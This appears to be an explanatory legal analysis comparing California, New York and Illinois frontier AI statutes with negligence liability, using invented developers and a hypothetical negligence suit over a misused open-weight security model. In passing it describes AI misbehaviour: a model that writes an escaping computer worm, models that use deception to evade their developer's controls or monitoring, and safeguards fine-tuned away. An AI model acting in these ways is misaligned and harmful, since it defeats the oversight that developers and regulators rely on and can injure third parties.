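# Frontier AI statutes that bind only the largest developers, and the negligence law that binds everyone

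## Two kinds of legal duty: a general rule and a list of covered firms

A frontier AI statute places safety or disclosure duties on the developers of the most compute-intensive general-purpose AI models. Three American states have passed one. California's governor signed the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on January 1, 2027, so California's is the only one in force at the end of 2026.

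All three acts cover very few firms. They apply only to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to those that also had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Both are still subject to negligence law, the part of American tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes a person pay for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Negligence law applies to developers of any size, but the statutes cover only the largest. This difference raises three questions: whether a legislature can justify the size limit, which dangerous models the limit leaves out, and whether being exempt from the statute helps a developer in court when it hurts someone.

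### Models, compute and weights

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* explains that a modern model consists of a vast array of numbers, called weights, which developers set through training rather than by hand. They start with more or less random numbers, give the model the first five words of a sentence like "The cat sat on a mat", compare its guess at the last word with the right answer, and adjust the weights to make the next guess slightly better. They repeat this over much of the text on the internet. After further training, the result is a foundation model, a single system that can work as a programmer, a research assistant or a customer-service agent, whereas older "narrow" models did one job each. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured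 in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Fine-tuning is additional training of an existing model, often on specialised examples, and it can add a skill or suppress a behaviour. A derivative model is one made by modifying another model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, run and change. The developer cannot take them back afterwards, and a person with modest technical skill can fine-tune the safeguards away. A developer that keeps the weights private and offers the model through a website or a programming interface can watch for misuse and cut users off, though imperfectly.

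This suggests a difficulty for any threshold, because compute describes how a model was made, while what the model can do depends partly on how people use and modify it later. Ramakrishnan notes that a little fine-tuning, or extra software around the model, can considerably improve its performance on a task, so a developer often cannot learn everything a model can do before releasing it.

### Negligence: a duty to everyone, and a lawsuit after the harm

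Suppose a company's researchers are testing a powerful new model and prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give this example in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* and think it plausible that existing law would make the company pay. For that to happen, the owner of a ruined machine has to sue and show that the elements of negligence are more likely than not to be met. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, lists those elements as duty, breach, causation and injury.

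Duty is usually easy to establish. A person or company owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, so the developer can owe a duty to the machine's owner even if the owner has no contract with it and has never heard of it. Courts recognise exceptions. A passer-by has no duty to rescue a stranger, and people generally have no duty to stop a third party from doing harm unless (among other cases) they actively made the danger worse. The rule on third parties will matter a good deal for models that criminals misuse.

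Breach means that the company fell short of reasonable care, and a jury ordinarily decides whether it did. The standard is objective, so in Choi's example the law judges a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver by the same measure. Following industry practice does not guarantee that a company will avoid liability, since a whole industry can be careless. In the worm case, the jury would have to decide whether a reasonably careful developer would have run that test with stronger containment. That question is vague, and Choi concedes that "reasonable care" works less well where experts disagree about good practice, as they long have in software.

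To prove causation, the owner must show that the damage would not have happened but for the company's carelessness, and that the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable to hold the company responsible (proximate cause). A company might argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. Choi thinks that argument is weak, because the developer only has to have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. He thinks the argument is stronger where an outsider has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently.

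Negligence also requires damage. A driver who runs a red light and hits nothing may get a ticket, but nobody can sue him for negligence. The damage normally has to be bodily injury or harm to property, and courts often dismiss claims for financial loss alone. For example, Ramakrishnan writes that if an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, existing negligence law gives the customer no claim against the developer, even if the developer was careless.

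No element of a negligence claim sets a threshold, such as a minimum revenue or amount of compute, below which a company owes no duty of care. Circumstances do affect how much care is reasonable.

Judges made most of this law, case by case and state by state, so there are fifty versions of it, which legislatures sometimes change. Courts have decided few cases about foundation models, so it is still fairly unclear how the law will apply to them. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of several cases over harm to teenagers who used chatbots. The company and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026. Other kinds of tort liability, such as the special rules for defective products, might also apply to developers, but no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence is the only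 tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

### Frontier AI statutes: duties written in advance

Suppose the same company, a year before the worm, is large enough for California's heaviest duties. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, the company must already have published a "frontier AI framework", a set of written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. By default, it must also send a state office a summary every three months of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

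New York's and Illinois's acts follow the same plan with some changes. Both cut the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours. Starting in 2028, Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

None of this depends on anyone getting hurt. If the company never publishes its framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation on an ordinary day when every model is behaving. In New York and Illinois the maximum rises to $3 million for later violations. The owner of the ruined machine cannot bring these cases. California reserves penalty suits for its attorney general, the New York State Legislature expressly declined to create a private right of action, and the Illinois attorney general has exclusive enforcement power according to Latham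 & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). (California does let one group of private people go to court under SB 53: safety staff whose employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.)

The statutes also concern a much narrower class of harm. "Catastrophic risk" in all three means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that no human is meaningfully supervising. If the worm did $20 million of damage and injured nobody, the company probably would not have to report it, but the machines' owners could still sue.

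| | Negligence law | Frontier AI statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Everyone | Developers above a compute line, with most duties only for those also above a revenue line |
| What it requires | Reasonable care toward people one foreseeably puts at risk | Published frameworks and reports, incident reporting, internal procedures; audits in Illinois |
| When it applies | The duty applies at all times, but a claim arises only after injury or damage | From the statute's effective date, with or without harm |
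| Who enforces it | The injured person, in a civil court | The state attorney general |
| What the remedy is | Damages paid to the injured person | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

### What each kind of law does badly

Lawyers call the statutory duties *ex ante* (before the event) and negligence liability *ex post* (after it). A company that expects to pay damages for accidents still has a reason to prevent them. But van der Merwe and colleagues, who wanted both kinds of law, thought regulation would probably be the better choice if a country could have only one.

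Their reasons are mostly practical. A lawsuit can take years, sometimes decades, and most claims settle without a ruling that anyone else can learn from. Victims may not know whom to sue. If a criminal uses a model to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that a model was involved. And a company cannot pay more than it has, which is a serious defect for a harm on the scale of a pandemic. Once the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns, making the harm ten times worse gives the company no more financial reason to take care.

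Ramakrishnan, a co-author of that article, argued in 2026 that the prospect of liability also gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose harm their models may be doing, and society relies on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. A duty to assess risks and publish the results counters that incentive, which is a fair argument for statutes roughly like the present ones. But he does not think these are enough. He calls American oversight of foundation models "anemic" and wants outside experts or officials with legal power to check developers' precautions.

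Negligence law has some advantages over a statute. Legislators have to guess which models will be dangerous and who will build them, whereas a jury knows what went wrong. Van der Merwe and colleagues also suspect that an industry would find it harder to capture courts in many states than a single agency, although they admit that rich defendants can influence courts too.

In negligence cases, courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness. In some situations the violation alone proves carelessness, under a rule called negligence per se. Compliance helps a defendant less, because courts usually regard it as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care.

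Of these two kinds of duty, a developer below the thresholds has only the general one, under negligence law. The frontier AI statutes don't require it to publish a framework or report incidents, so the first outsider to examine its precautions may be a lawyer for someone it has injured.

### Disclosure without a general duty of care

In 2024, California nearly enacted a frontier AI statute that worked like a tougher duty of care for big companies. The legislature approved the bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. It would have required covered developers to write and follow safety protocols that embodied the "developer's duty to take reasonable care" (quoted in Choi) against producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

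SB 53 contains no general duty of care. Analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. They also called it "light-touch" and narrower than its predecessor. The phrase "due care" appears once, in the opening findings, where lawmakers observed that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking it. Findings explain why a legislature acted, and this one creates no obligation. New York's legislators copied the sentence into their own findings and also left it out of the operative sections. The Illinois sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports contain no general duty of care either.

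A large frontier developer must, however, comply with its own framework, which must describe how it applies safeguards. An attorney general could therefore penalise the company for dangerous conduct, at least where it had promised to behave otherwise. But because the company writes the framework itself, it could make modest promises, keep them fully and still be careless by the standard a jury would apply.

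Whether a statute imposes a duty of disclosure or a duty of care affects every developer it leaves out. If SB 1047 had become law, a small company could have argued in court that the legislature had considered who owes reasonable care in building AI models and had named only the large developers. That argument is much harder to make from SB 53, because its thresholds determine who must publish, report and follow a written framework.

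## Checking whether a frontier AI statute covers a developer

The California, New York and Illinois acts cover a developer only if it trained a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A covered developer has some duties whatever its revenue, and more if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

The wording comes from the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). New York copied the key definitions almost word for word, and Illinois made one change that may matter. Anyone checking New York's rules needs the amended act, because summaries of the old one still circulate. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues listed a New York requirement of $100 million in compute costs, but the state had dropped it in March, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

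Here are four invented developers and the answers the test gives for them:

| Developer | Training | Revenue last year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 operations on its own general-purpose model | $5 billion | Large frontier developer in all three states |
| B, a start-up | 2 × 10^26 operations on its own general-purpose model | $40 million | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
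| C | 3 × 10^25 operations added to someone else's open-weight model, which had taken 8 × 10^25 | Could be anything | Unsettled; probably uncovered in California and New York |
| D, a group of five people | 2 × 10^24 operations on a specialised biology model | None | Uncovered |

### Is it a foundation model?

A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The models behind general chatbots plainly qualify.

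D's model probably doesn't qualify. If it was trained only on DNA and protein sequences and produces only more sequences, it is hard to call its output general. On the other hand, a data set with the genomes of thousands of species is broad in one sense, and biologists might adapt the model to dozens of different jobs. The acts don't define "broad" or "distinctive".

This point makes no difference to D, whose training compute is a fiftieth of the statutes' threshold. It would matter a great deal to a company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a biology model. That company could argue that its model is too specialised to be a foundation model and that it therefore has no duties under the statutes, even if the model was very good at designing pathogens.

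D's informality, by contrast, does not exempt it. New York and Illinois both define a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, so five friends with no company can be a frontier developer if they train a big enough model. Government bodies appear to fall outside that definition because it ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". New York also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. California and Illinois have no such exemption.

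### Did training take more than 10^26 operations?

The 10^26 threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed, so a slow computer can cross it if it runs for long enough. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) mistakenly describes the threshold in the earlier California bill, SB 1047, as operations "per second".

A common rule of thumb gives a first estimate:

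training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

So for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

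6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is about a sixteenth of the statutory line. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 45 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) = 1.08 × 10^26

That model exceeds the threshold by only 8%. If the developer had stopped at 41 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.84 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The rule of thumb isn't accurate enough to settle a case this close, so a developer near the threshold would need to calculate the total from its own training logs.

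"Mixture-of-experts" models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the formula should count only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, would take about 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Suppose a developer has 30,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy. Together they do 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^26 in about 96 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that costs around $140 million. B's model took twice as much compute, so B probably spent about $280 million on it, seven times its annual revenue. Most of that money must have come from investors.

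The formula covers the main training run, but the statutory total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts. Cooley points out that this later training can push a model over the threshold when the main run did not. For example, a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model.

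The acts don't specify whether a developer must count the compute used when one model writes practice problems for another, or the compute used in abandoned trial runs. They also don't adjust for numerical precision, so a low-precision operation counts the same as a more demanding high-precision one.

A person who has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold is already a frontier developer, even though the model isn't finished. A developer therefore can't wait for the final compute count to check whether it is covered.

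### Did this developer do the training?

This step excludes most companies that use frontier models, such as a bank that pays for access to A's model, because they have not trained one themselves. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's act.

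C's case is harder because C did train something. The model it started from took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and C added 3 × 10^25. Each figure is below the threshold, but their total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above it.

The check starts with the model, then turns to its developer. All three acts count the operations used in the original training run together with those used in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. They don't say that the same developer must have done both, so on the natural reading C's modified model is a frontier model, even though no single developer used 10^26 operations on it.

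C is not necessarily a frontier developer. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who for that model "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the definition of a frontier model requires. C used 3 × 10^25 operations, and somebody else used the rest.

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from the weeks before the bill passed, argues that the definition covers only a person who used the compute themselves, so firms that fine-tune other people's models have no obligations. On that reading, a company with far more than $500 million in revenue could stay outside the act by licensing a model and customising it. A reader objected in a comment that the bill's definition of training compute expressly includes the original run, and asked why that run wouldn't be included for someone who is fine-tuning.

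That objection is reasonable because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, and the rule for adding up compute is arguably one of those specifications. California's act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

Practical guides to the acts give different advice. Cooley tells companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to assess whether this brings them within New York's law, but doesn't say whether it does. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to list every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate its cumulative compute, which fits the reader's view better. DWT tells companies to ask whether their own training exceeds the threshold, which fits the post's view.

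The narrower reading is probably right for California and New York. A frontier model has by definition taken more than 10^26 operations, so if other people's compute counted toward the developer's share, the words "the person has used" would add very little. (The words "intends to use" would still cover a training run that has started but not finished.) The broader reading also sets no minimum for the developer's own compute, so a student who spent fifty dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model of B's size and posted the result online would become a frontier developer with a duty to publish a transparency report, unless a court decided that the change wasn't "material".

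California's legislators had already considered a bill that set a minimum amount of compute for fine-tuning. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, the bill covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no such rule. C would have escaped the earlier rule too, because although it added exactly enough compute, the model it started from was below 10^26 operations and so wasn't covered. New York's original act treated a model as a frontier model if it was made from one by knowledge distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one. The legislature deleted that provision in 2026. A developer that distils a frontier model into a smaller one now seems to count only the compute for the smaller model, although the text doesn't address the point directly.

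C is more exposed in Illinois because the General Assembly left out the words "the person has used". The Illinois act defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. If those specifications include the original run, C's argument is weaker. C could still reply that the computing power it trained with was its own 3 × 10^25.

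So the answer for C is not settled. If the narrower reading is correct, C's model is a frontier model that has no frontier developer, because the original developer never trained a frontier model and C didn't use enough compute. Nobody would have to publish a report on it or tell a state about an incident. New York's new oversight office can make rules and might resolve the question there. California's agencies have no comparable rulemaking power under SB 53.

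How much C should worry depends mostly on its revenue. If C is small, the broader reading requires it to write a short report for each model and to report serious incidents, and it could simply comply. If C has $2 billion in revenue, that reading makes it a large frontier developer with the same duties as A.

A related question is whether A must publish a new transparency report if it publishes its weights and a stranger substantially modifies the model. *More on SB 53* recommended adding a sentence saying that it need not, but the legislature didn't add one. However, the duty arises when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, and A has a good argument that it doesn't deploy a version it never made and may never have heard of.

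### Did revenue exceed $500 million?

This question applies only to frontier developers. Revenue does not affect the status of D or a bank, because neither has trained a frontier model.

The figure is gross revenue, so neither B's spending on chips nor the money it raised from investors affects it. B's $40 million is far below the threshold. New York's original act instead covered developers that had spent more than $5 million in compute on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. On the estimate above, B spent around $280 million, so it would have had the full set of duties.

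B can still cross the revenue line without selling anything more. The acts add in the revenue of every affiliate, whether or not it comes from AI. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. Suppose a retail chain with $470 million in revenue buys B. Together they have $510 million, so B is now a large frontier developer. The result is the same if a holding company with no revenue of its own controls both the chain and B. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. A frontier developer controlled by any of them would be a large one.

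The acts don't define "control". A majority of the voting shares would surely be enough. A harder case is a cloud company that owns 30% of B, has a seat on its board and supplies all its chips. Such an arrangement is plausible, because a start-up that spends seven times its revenue on compute needs a rich backer. If the cloud company controls B, B is a large frontier developer.

The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so if B's own revenue jumps to $600 million in 2027, B becomes large on January 1, 2028. The rule is less clear for acquisitions. If the retail chain buys B in June 2027, the text could mean that B counts the chain's 2026 revenue from that day, since the chain is now an affiliate. It could also mean that B counts only the revenue of companies that were already its affiliates in 2026. The first reading seems more natural, and a cautious buyer would want a framework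 ready before the deal closes. Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days before it has to arrange an audit. The California and New York acts include no express grace period.

### What a covered developer owes

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
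| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer | Yes | Not in the act | Yes |
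| Published frontier AI framework, and compliance with it | Large only | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2028 |
| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | Large only | Yes | Not in the act | Yes |
| Disclosure statement on ownership, and a share of the regulator's costs | Large only | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
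| Independent audit | Large only | No | No | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, in a suit by the attorney general | Large only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Act takes effect | | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

The transparency report that B must publish only has to give B's website, a way to contact B, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. B can put all of this in the model card, the technical description that developers often publish with a model. The report doesn't have to cover the model's dangers. B doesn't have to test whether its model could help someone make a weapon, and if it does test, it doesn't have to publish the results.

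The acts require B to report four kinds of critical safety incident. In the first, someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results. In the second, a catastrophic risk materialises. In the third, the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt. In the fourth, a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is harmed. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

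The penalty provisions in all three acts name only large frontier developers, so if B fails to report an incident, it breaks the law but faces no penalty under any of the acts. The exception is California's whistleblower rules, which let an employee who sues B for retaliation ask for an injunction and recover attorney's fees. Unlike the rest of the act, those rules refer to foundation models in general, so B's safety staff can also report a catastrophic danger from one of its smaller models.

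A has much more to do. Its framework must cover ten topics, including how A decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. A must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. It may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

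The maximum penalties are small for a company of A's size. A $1 million penalty is 0.02% of its revenue, and a $3 million penalty is 0.06%. SB 53's maximum was once $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and New York's original act allowed up to $30 million for repeat violations. New York and Illinois can also charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement.

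DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules as starting in 2027, and frameworks and audits as starting in 2028. The Illinois act sets no later date for transparency reports or incident reports, so A and B should assume that these duties begin on January 1, 2027. A's transparency report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028, but A can use the framework it already has because of California's act.

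A state's act can cover a developer based elsewhere. New York's applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so A is covered if New Yorkers can use its model. California's has no express territorial limit, though Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that California law doesn't apply to conduct outside the state. Federal law could also displace all of these duties. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 itself doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

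The definitions may also change. California's Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend updates to the legislature, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered and whether outsiders can verify this. The enacted law leaves any change to the legislature, although an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered.

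### Which companies are covered now

No state has yet had to publish a list of covered developers. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), a July news report, gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that Illinois's act covers. Google, Meta and xAI are the other obvious candidates. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer, charts models from all five companies against the 10^26 threshold, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI that run up to 2025.

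Other lists of frontier models need more caution. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples, but it used "frontier" in the everyday sense of "most advanced" and gave no compute figures. A model can be frontier in that sense and still fall below the statute's compute threshold.

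From 2027, New York and Illinois must each publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Developers like B don't have to file, so they won't be listed. The public will have to identify them from their transparency reports, if they publish any.

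## Applying negligence to a developer the statutes leave out

Developer C probably falls outside the California and New York acts, because it added only 3 × 10^25 operations to an open-weight model that someone else trained. Suppose C fine-tuned that model to find and fix security holes in software, then published the new weights for free. Three months later, a criminal downloaded them and used the model to break into the control systems of several food-processing plants. Machinery overheated and burned, two workers were injured, and the damage came to $200 million. C had never tested whether its model would help with an attack like this.

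At the chip prices assumed earlier, C's training run cost about $42 million. Suppose this used up nearly all of C's investors' money, leaving C with $2 million. The company that owns the plants sues C for negligence in California.

### Duty

Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code largely settles whether a developer outside the frontier AI statutes owes a duty of care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) summarises the section as making every person responsible for an injury that their "want of ordinary care or skill" causes to someone else. The rule dates from 1872 and makes no exception for small businesses.

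Courts in other states often reach a similar result through the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes American tort law. Under section 7, which Ramakrishnan quotes, a person ordinarily owes reasonable care when their conduct "creates a risk of physical harm".

C's lawyers would focus on the word "ordinarily". Courts sometimes decide that nobody owes a duty in a whole category of cases, even where the harm was foreseeable, because liability would do too much damage elsewhere. A comment to section 19 of the Restatement gives the example of car dealers. Dealers can foresee that some customers will drive badly, but courts have ruled that they needn't check whether a buyer has a valid licence. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that an employer owed no duty to a worker's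 wife who caught Covid-19 from him, partly because of the burden such a duty would place on the community.

C would say that publishing a coding tool is like selling a car, and could add that open security tools help people who defend computer systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote in 2024 that security specialists generally think the benefits of publishing such tools outweigh the harm. Whether this holds for powerful AI models is unresolved.

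Against C, the plant owner can cite *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory that held anthrax owed a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people. C's model is much less dangerous than anthrax, but C trained it to find weaknesses in software, so criminal use was not a remote possibility.

Courts may well divide on this. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over the misuse of AI as they have over gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings. Some people in the AI industry think a developer should never be liable for what others do with its model. Ramakrishnan calls that view indefensible, though he also thinks judges should perhaps dismiss many misuse claims early. C's best chance of avoiding a trial is probably a ruling that it owed no duty. Any developer could seek that ruling, and it would depend on what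 the model does and how C released it, not on C's size.

Even if C owes a duty to the plant owner, it doesn't owe one to everybody who lost money. The owner can claim for the burned machinery, and the workers for their injuries, medical bills and lost wages. A supermarket whose shelves were empty for a month has lost only profits, so most courts would dismiss its claim. Choi notes that a minority of courts allow claims for purely financial losses when they can limit such claims in some identifiable way, and that data-breach cases have become a notable exception. If the criminal entered a company's network without damaging anything, the company would probably recover nothing for the cost of investigating.

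A worker who escaped unhurt but couldn't sleep for six months would also have difficulty recovering damages, because courts allow claims for emotional harm alone only in narrow circumstances. For simplicity, we assume the whole $200 million is physical damage and injury.

### Breach

The plant owner must next show that C was careless. Under a standard California instruction, jurors must decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. C might argue that having very little money is part of its situation.

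It mostly doesn't. Choi writes that the law would hold every AI modeller, "from unpaid hobbyist to paid expert", to what a reasonably prudent modeller would know. C can't excuse itself by saying it had never heard of a common safety test, but it doesn't have to use methods from recent research that few developers have adopted. Courts can also consider someone's role, so they might expect more of a person who trains models than of one who cleans data. C chose to train and publish a security model, so a jury would compare it with other developers doing that work.

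The best-known account of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank, at a time when the man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of taking precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

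B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. For those, P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose C could have hired outside specialists to test the model, and that testing it and fixing what they found would have cost $150,000. This would have lowered the chance of a $200 million attack by 0.2 percentage points. The expected harm it would have prevented is

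0.002 × $200 million = $400,000

That is more than $150,000, so under the Hand formula C was negligent to leave out the test.

Nobody could measure a change of 0.2 percentage points in the risk of an event this rare, but the jury doesn't need the exact number. The test was worth its cost if it lowered the chance of the attack by more than 0.075 percentage points, since 0.00075 × $200 million is $150,000. In practice, jurors usually hear experts disagree about how much the test would have helped and then use their judgment, without seeing the formula.

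C's $2 million doesn't enter into this calculation. The burden is the cost of the precaution, regardless of how hard it is for a particular defendant to pay. If C can't afford a test that a careful developer would run, it can wait until it has the money, or not release the model. Lord Reid took that view in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. He said that people shouldn't play cricket in a place where they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. The club won because the risk was very small. American courts have reasoned similarly about drugs that are too harmful for anyone to use. C would also have trouble persuading a jury that it couldn't find $150,000, less than half a percent of what it had spent on training.

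Size can still matter indirectly. A small developer may have only a few hundred users and a weak model, so there is less harm to prevent and fewer precautions are worth their cost. It may also have to hire outsiders for work that a large laboratory's staff would do more cheaply, and the extra expense counts as part of the burden. Neither point helps C much.

Some precautions also burden other people. If the only way to prevent the attack was to keep the weights private, B would have to include the model's value to everyone who would have used it to repair their software, which could be far more than $150,000. As a middle option, C could have staged the release, giving the model first to the operators of important systems so that they could fix weaknesses before criminals had the model. C's failure to consider this might be easier to criticise than its decision to publish.

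### Causation

Causation may be the hardest element to prove. The plant owner has to show that the criminal used C's model and needed it, and that testing would have led C to change the model or hold it back.

Open release makes even the first of these difficult. If C had offered the model through its own website, it would have had logs of what users asked for, but it has no record of what people do with downloaded weights. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards developers for choosing the riskier release. Negligence law reduces that reward, because a jury can find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

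C could also argue that the criminal would have succeeded with another model. If the original open-weight model was nearly as good at breaking into systems, C's fine-tuning made little difference. This would be a strong defense if the evidence supported it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, thinks problems of proof like these will defeat many good claims. Because AI models are opaque, a victim may be unable to show that more testing would have revealed the fault that hurt them. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules on causation once a plaintiff has strong evidence of carelessness. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign warning guests that there wasn't one. Nobody saw them drown, so their family couldn't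 prove that a lifeguard would have saved them. California's Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its carelessness hadn't caused the deaths.

A court might give the plant owner the same help in showing that testing would have changed C's decision. It is less likely to excuse the owner from showing that the criminal used C's model.

The criminal's choice to attack doesn't necessarily protect C. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend under which a third party's crime breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it. Developers and researchers have warned publicly about AI-assisted hacking for years, so C would find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

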